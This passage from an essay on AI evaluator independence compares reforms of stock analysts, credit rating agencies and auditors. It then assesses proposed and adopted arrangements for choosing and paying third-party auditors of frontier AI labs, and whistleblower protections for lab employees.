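Chen and Palmon, in *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD*, looked for signs of withheld criticism in analysts' recommendations from 1993 to 2019. Up to 2000, analysts were more likely to downgrade a share than upgrade it after a sharp fall in its price, but about equally likely to do either after a sharp rise. They may have been holding back bad news until a fall made it safer to publish. The imbalance was weaker from 2001, which is consistent with analysts holding back less.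 However, analysts copying each other could also have produced the original imbalance, and later reforms may have helped to reduce it. Chen and Palmon cite earlier research which found that analysts covered fewer companies and took longer to issue forecasts after Regulation FD.

The next reforms separated analysts from their own firms' investment bankers. In 2003 ten large firms settled allegations that bankers had pressured analysts to publish misleading research. Two more settled in 2004, bringing the total payments to over $1.4 billion. The firms had to stop bankers from influencing analysts' pay or choosing which companies analysts covered. Rules introduced from 2002 imposed similar limits on the whole industry, though some were weaker. In 2003 the industry's regulators also banned firms from retaliating against analysts who criticised a banking client.

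Analysts became less optimistic after these reforms, according to five of the six studies on the question in *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. One study found that the ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations peaked at 35 to 1 and had fallen to 3 to 1 by June 2003. But the decline began in mid-2000, as the internet bubble was bursting and two years before the first of the industry rules took effect. The studies disagreed about whether the reforms made earnings forecasts more accurate.

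Comparing banks that settled with banks that did not gives better evidence. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) found that analysts at the settling banks became much less biased towards their banks' clients, but that strong bias persisted at the others. The industry rules and the falling market affected both groups, so the settlement itself probably caused the difference.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative after the reforms. GAO reports that affiliated analysts largely stopped issuing more "buy" recommendations than unaffiliated ones, but remained less likely to say "hold" or "sell". So the reforms seem to have reduced excessive praise more than they brought out missing criticism.

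The settlement may have harmed research coverage. Markets Media reported that Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, blamed it for a decline in research since 2004, especially on small and medium-sized companies. A dissertation, *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact*, found that star analysts left the banks and that companies had to accept worse research as a result. The settlement also made the banks spend about $450 million in total on independent research for their customers, but only for five years.

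In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a court has since approved the change. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, argued that this could let bankers corrupt research again. Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, the body that writes the industry's rules, disagreed. In *Time to Move On*, he says that a FINRA rule now bars bankers from reviewing draft research or influencing analysts' pay, at the settling firms and at over 250 others. He also points out that in 2014 analysts from both groups of firms broke the rules while competing for the same share sale, so the settlement hadn't prevented it. But the general rules hadn't prevented it either, and in the study by Corwin and colleagues, the banks that stayed biased were those subject only to the general rules.

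Trading commissions became the main source of money for research once banking fees mattered less, as *Broker Trading Volume* explains, and they also reward optimism. The EU tackled this in January 2018 by making fund managers pay for research separately from trading. Big investors objected that fixed fees would make it harder to reward good analysts. Guo and Mota (2021), in *Should Information Be Sold Separately?*, found that fewer analysts covered each company after the change, but that the less accurate ones tended to leave and those who stayed improved. They may have improved by working harder rather than by flattering companies less.

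The EU and Britain later relaxed the rule, partly because they worried about research on smaller companies. The EU exempted such research in 2021, and in 2024 both decided to allow joint payments for research on companies of any size. Yet Guo and Mota found that coverage fell mainly among large companies, which can usually lose some analysts and still be well covered.

None of these reforms stops a company's managers from snubbing an analyst who downgrades its stock. The ban on retaliation applies only to the analyst's own employer. An AI evaluator might likewise be well protected from her employer and still have reason to worry about how the lab she evaluates will treat her.

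### Ratings that investors pay for

Credit ratings let us compare two ways of paying for the same judgement. Strobl and Xia (2011), whose study Duflo and colleagues describe, looked at companies rated by two agencies. Issuers paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Commercial pressure would produce this pattern, which is hard to explain by the agencies' methods alone.

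But an agency that charges investors may struggle to earn enough, because investors can pass a rating on to people who haven't paid for it. Investors also have their own biases. A fund that already owns a bond won't welcome a downgrade, and one that is allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds might prefer a generous rating. If governments or insurance companies paid for AI evaluations, evaluators would similarly have new customers to please.

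Charging issuers in advance is a smaller change that still lets them choose who rates their next deal. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge this way, so that an agency would earn something even if the issuer took its business elsewhere.

The Dodd-Frank Act requires a rating agency to conduct a look-back review when an analyst leaves to join a company she helped to rate during the previous year. The agency must check whether the conflict of interest influenced the rating and correct it if so. This protects later investors better than earlier ones, who may have bought the company's bonds at the wrong price. It also does little to deter the analyst, since she already has the new job by then.

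EU rules limit a lead analyst to four years on the same company. Fracassi and colleagues found that analysts became more optimistic and less accurate the longer they covered a company, which supports such a limit. But Gujarat's three-year limit didn't keep its auditors honest. Rotation prevents long friendships, but auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if the client picks the replacement.

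### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is easier to adopt than any of these reforms because it leaves the conflict of interest in place and relies on readers to take it into account. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, relies heavily on disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had seen it up close sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. The guessers knew about the second group's incentive in only some cases.

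Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they guessed higher than those who didn't know. Advisers may have exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed because they expected guessers to discount their advice, or because they felt it was acceptable to exaggerate once guessers had been warned.

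These advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect. An AI evaluator signs her work, and other experts can criticise it, so disclosure is unlikely to make her exaggerate as freely as they did. Disclosure may also discourage people from taking on conflicts of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

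An evaluator who has shares in a lab or a job offer from it can sell the shares or decline the offer instead of disclosing them, but she can't as easily stop hoping for another invitation.

### Who would choose and pay in AI

Most of the arrangements that AI companies, researchers and governments have proposed or adopted leave at least one of these decisions to the lab.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Must labs take part? |
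|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund, proposed in 2025 | The fund | Labs together, perhaps with donors | No |
| Federal clearinghouse, proposed in September 2026 | The clearinghouse | Labs, through a fee | No |
| Audit levels, proposed in January 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | No |
| European scoring of evaluators, in preparation | Normally the lab | Normally the lab | Partly |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Probably the lab | Probably the lab | Yes |
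| White House commitments for December 2026 | The lab | The lab | No |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed a pooled fund in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They point to German factory owners who founded a joint inspection association after a steam boiler exploded in 1865. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. A nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and move them between companies after a set period. The plan would also create a protected channel for reporting interference and penalize companies that retaliate.

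A pooled fund makes it harder for one lab to punish one critic. Suppose five labs each pay in $20 million a year, and the fund splits the money equally among 20 evaluators, giving each $5 million. If one lab leaves over a harsh report, the evaluator who wrote it loses $1 million a year, whereas a lab that paid her directly could have withdrawn all $5 million. But the other 19 evaluators also lose $1 million each, so they might urge her to be gentler. If contributions were compulsory, labs couldn't threaten to leave.

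*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would fund it through fees. This is close to the first two parts of the Gujarat experiment. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors under government oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But a politically controlled clearinghouse could make auditors careful about criticising companies that the government favours.

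The clearinghouse would also have to withstand complaints from labs. In the earlier example, the critic stayed quiet if speaking gave her more than about a 5.6% chance of losing the relationship. If she valued the clearinghouse's work as much as she had valued the lab's, and one harsh report in ten led to an evaluator losing her accreditation, she would still stay quiet. Assigning evaluators by lottery is safer than letting an official choose them, because a complaint can't change the next draw, as long as the official can't remove her name from the pool.

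A voluntary system may also attract mainly labs that expect good results. Readers could treat a lab's absence as a bad sign, but only if most of its competitors take part. Otherwise, a lab that stays out can say it is protecting trade secrets.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit to show readers how much an auditor checked and how much she took on trust. The first matches the best current practice. The second uses more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. Even a high level wouldn't guarantee candour, because an auditor could see everything and still want the lab to hire her again.

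The proposal therefore includes separate protections for independence. Labs would have to accept standard terms that stop them from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people moving between labs and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The proposal also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A government-backed nonprofit would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a US board oversees the accountants of listed companies. If this nonprofit repeated some audits, it would provide something like Gujarat's back-checks.

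The European Commission's AI Office plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess the risks of the most capable models, and a code of practice sets out when they should use outside evaluators. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop in July 2026 at which experts from 19 organisations discussed the scoring. Evaluators should be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. A scoring system can easily count fees and shares, but it will have trouble measuring how much an evaluator wants to be invited back. If labs can choose freely among evaluators with good scores, they can still choose the most lenient one.

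An Illinois law is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These developers will no longer be able to go without an auditor, but they may be able to replace one they dislike. Mandatory audits can also achieve little if the law covers too few kinds of system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a New York City law on AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

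The White House commitments are more immediate but weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that the promises are voluntary and that the companies have set no date for finishing the audits. The underlying accord has no definition of independence, no criteria for who qualifies as an auditor and no guidance on handling conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, thinks two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right about the gap in the accord.

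Six companies looking for auditors at once could still make evaluators a bit more willing to criticize a lab, because an evaluator who expects other offers loses less if one lab drops her. Competition won't help much if labs bar her from working for their competitors, or if the competitors also prefer lenient auditors.

### Protection for people inside the labs

Employees can raise concerns without waiting for a lab to invite an evaluator. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't punish them for warning the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

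This lowers q in the critic's rule when the warning goes to the authorities. But this part of the law doesn't protect an employee who takes the same concern to a journalist, so the public may never hear of it. The law also covers only some employees, and outside evaluators aren't employees. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, is broader and includes contractors, but neither law can make a lab renew an evaluator's invitation.

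### Too few evaluators without ties

The main objection to these reforms is that few people are both qualified to judge frontier models and free of ties to the labs. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he says auditors who work inside a lab and go to its Friday drinks will also find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. A strict independence rule might leave nobody competent to do the work, but relaxing it might mean the reforms change very little.

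The best reply is the Gujarat experiment, in which the same audit firms reported more honestly when the factories no longer chose or paid them. A country can therefore improve its audits without finding new auditors. The same change should work for an AI evaluator who is mainly worried about her next contract. It won't help much if she owns stock in the lab, or if she trained with its staff and sincerely shares their assumptions.

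A ban on evaluators with ties to labs can also apply to one lab at a time. Suppose that 100 people could do the work and 70 of them have ties, 14 to each of five labs. Banning everyone with a tie to any lab leaves 30 people, while banning only those with ties to the lab under assessment leaves 86. Some of the extra 56 might be too harsh on a lab that competes with their own, but a second evaluator could check their criticisms. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that organisations form joint teams, so that no single organisation needs every kind of expertise.

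Governments could increase the number of evaluators by guaranteeing them steady work. The Federation of American Scientists wants the clearinghouse's fees to support new auditing firms for the same reason. But training people takes time, and the labs will try to hire many of them. A long cooling-off period would keep some at the evaluators but might discourage others from joining. It could also weaken an incentive to do accurate work, since analysts at Moody's became more accurate in the year before they left for investment banks.

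The people who repeat the checks don't have to come from the same small group. In Gujarat they came from engineering colleges that weren't allowed to audit those factories themselves, so they had no reason to court the factories as clients. Universities or government institutes could do this for AI if labs had to give them access. They could repeat a few important tests without mastering everything about a model.

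Frequent rotation would waste some of the expertise that exists. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to understand each client, as the accountant of a big company does. An evaluator who spends three months learning how a lab's systems work shouldn't have to move on after four months. She could stay for two years if somebody else decides where she goes next.
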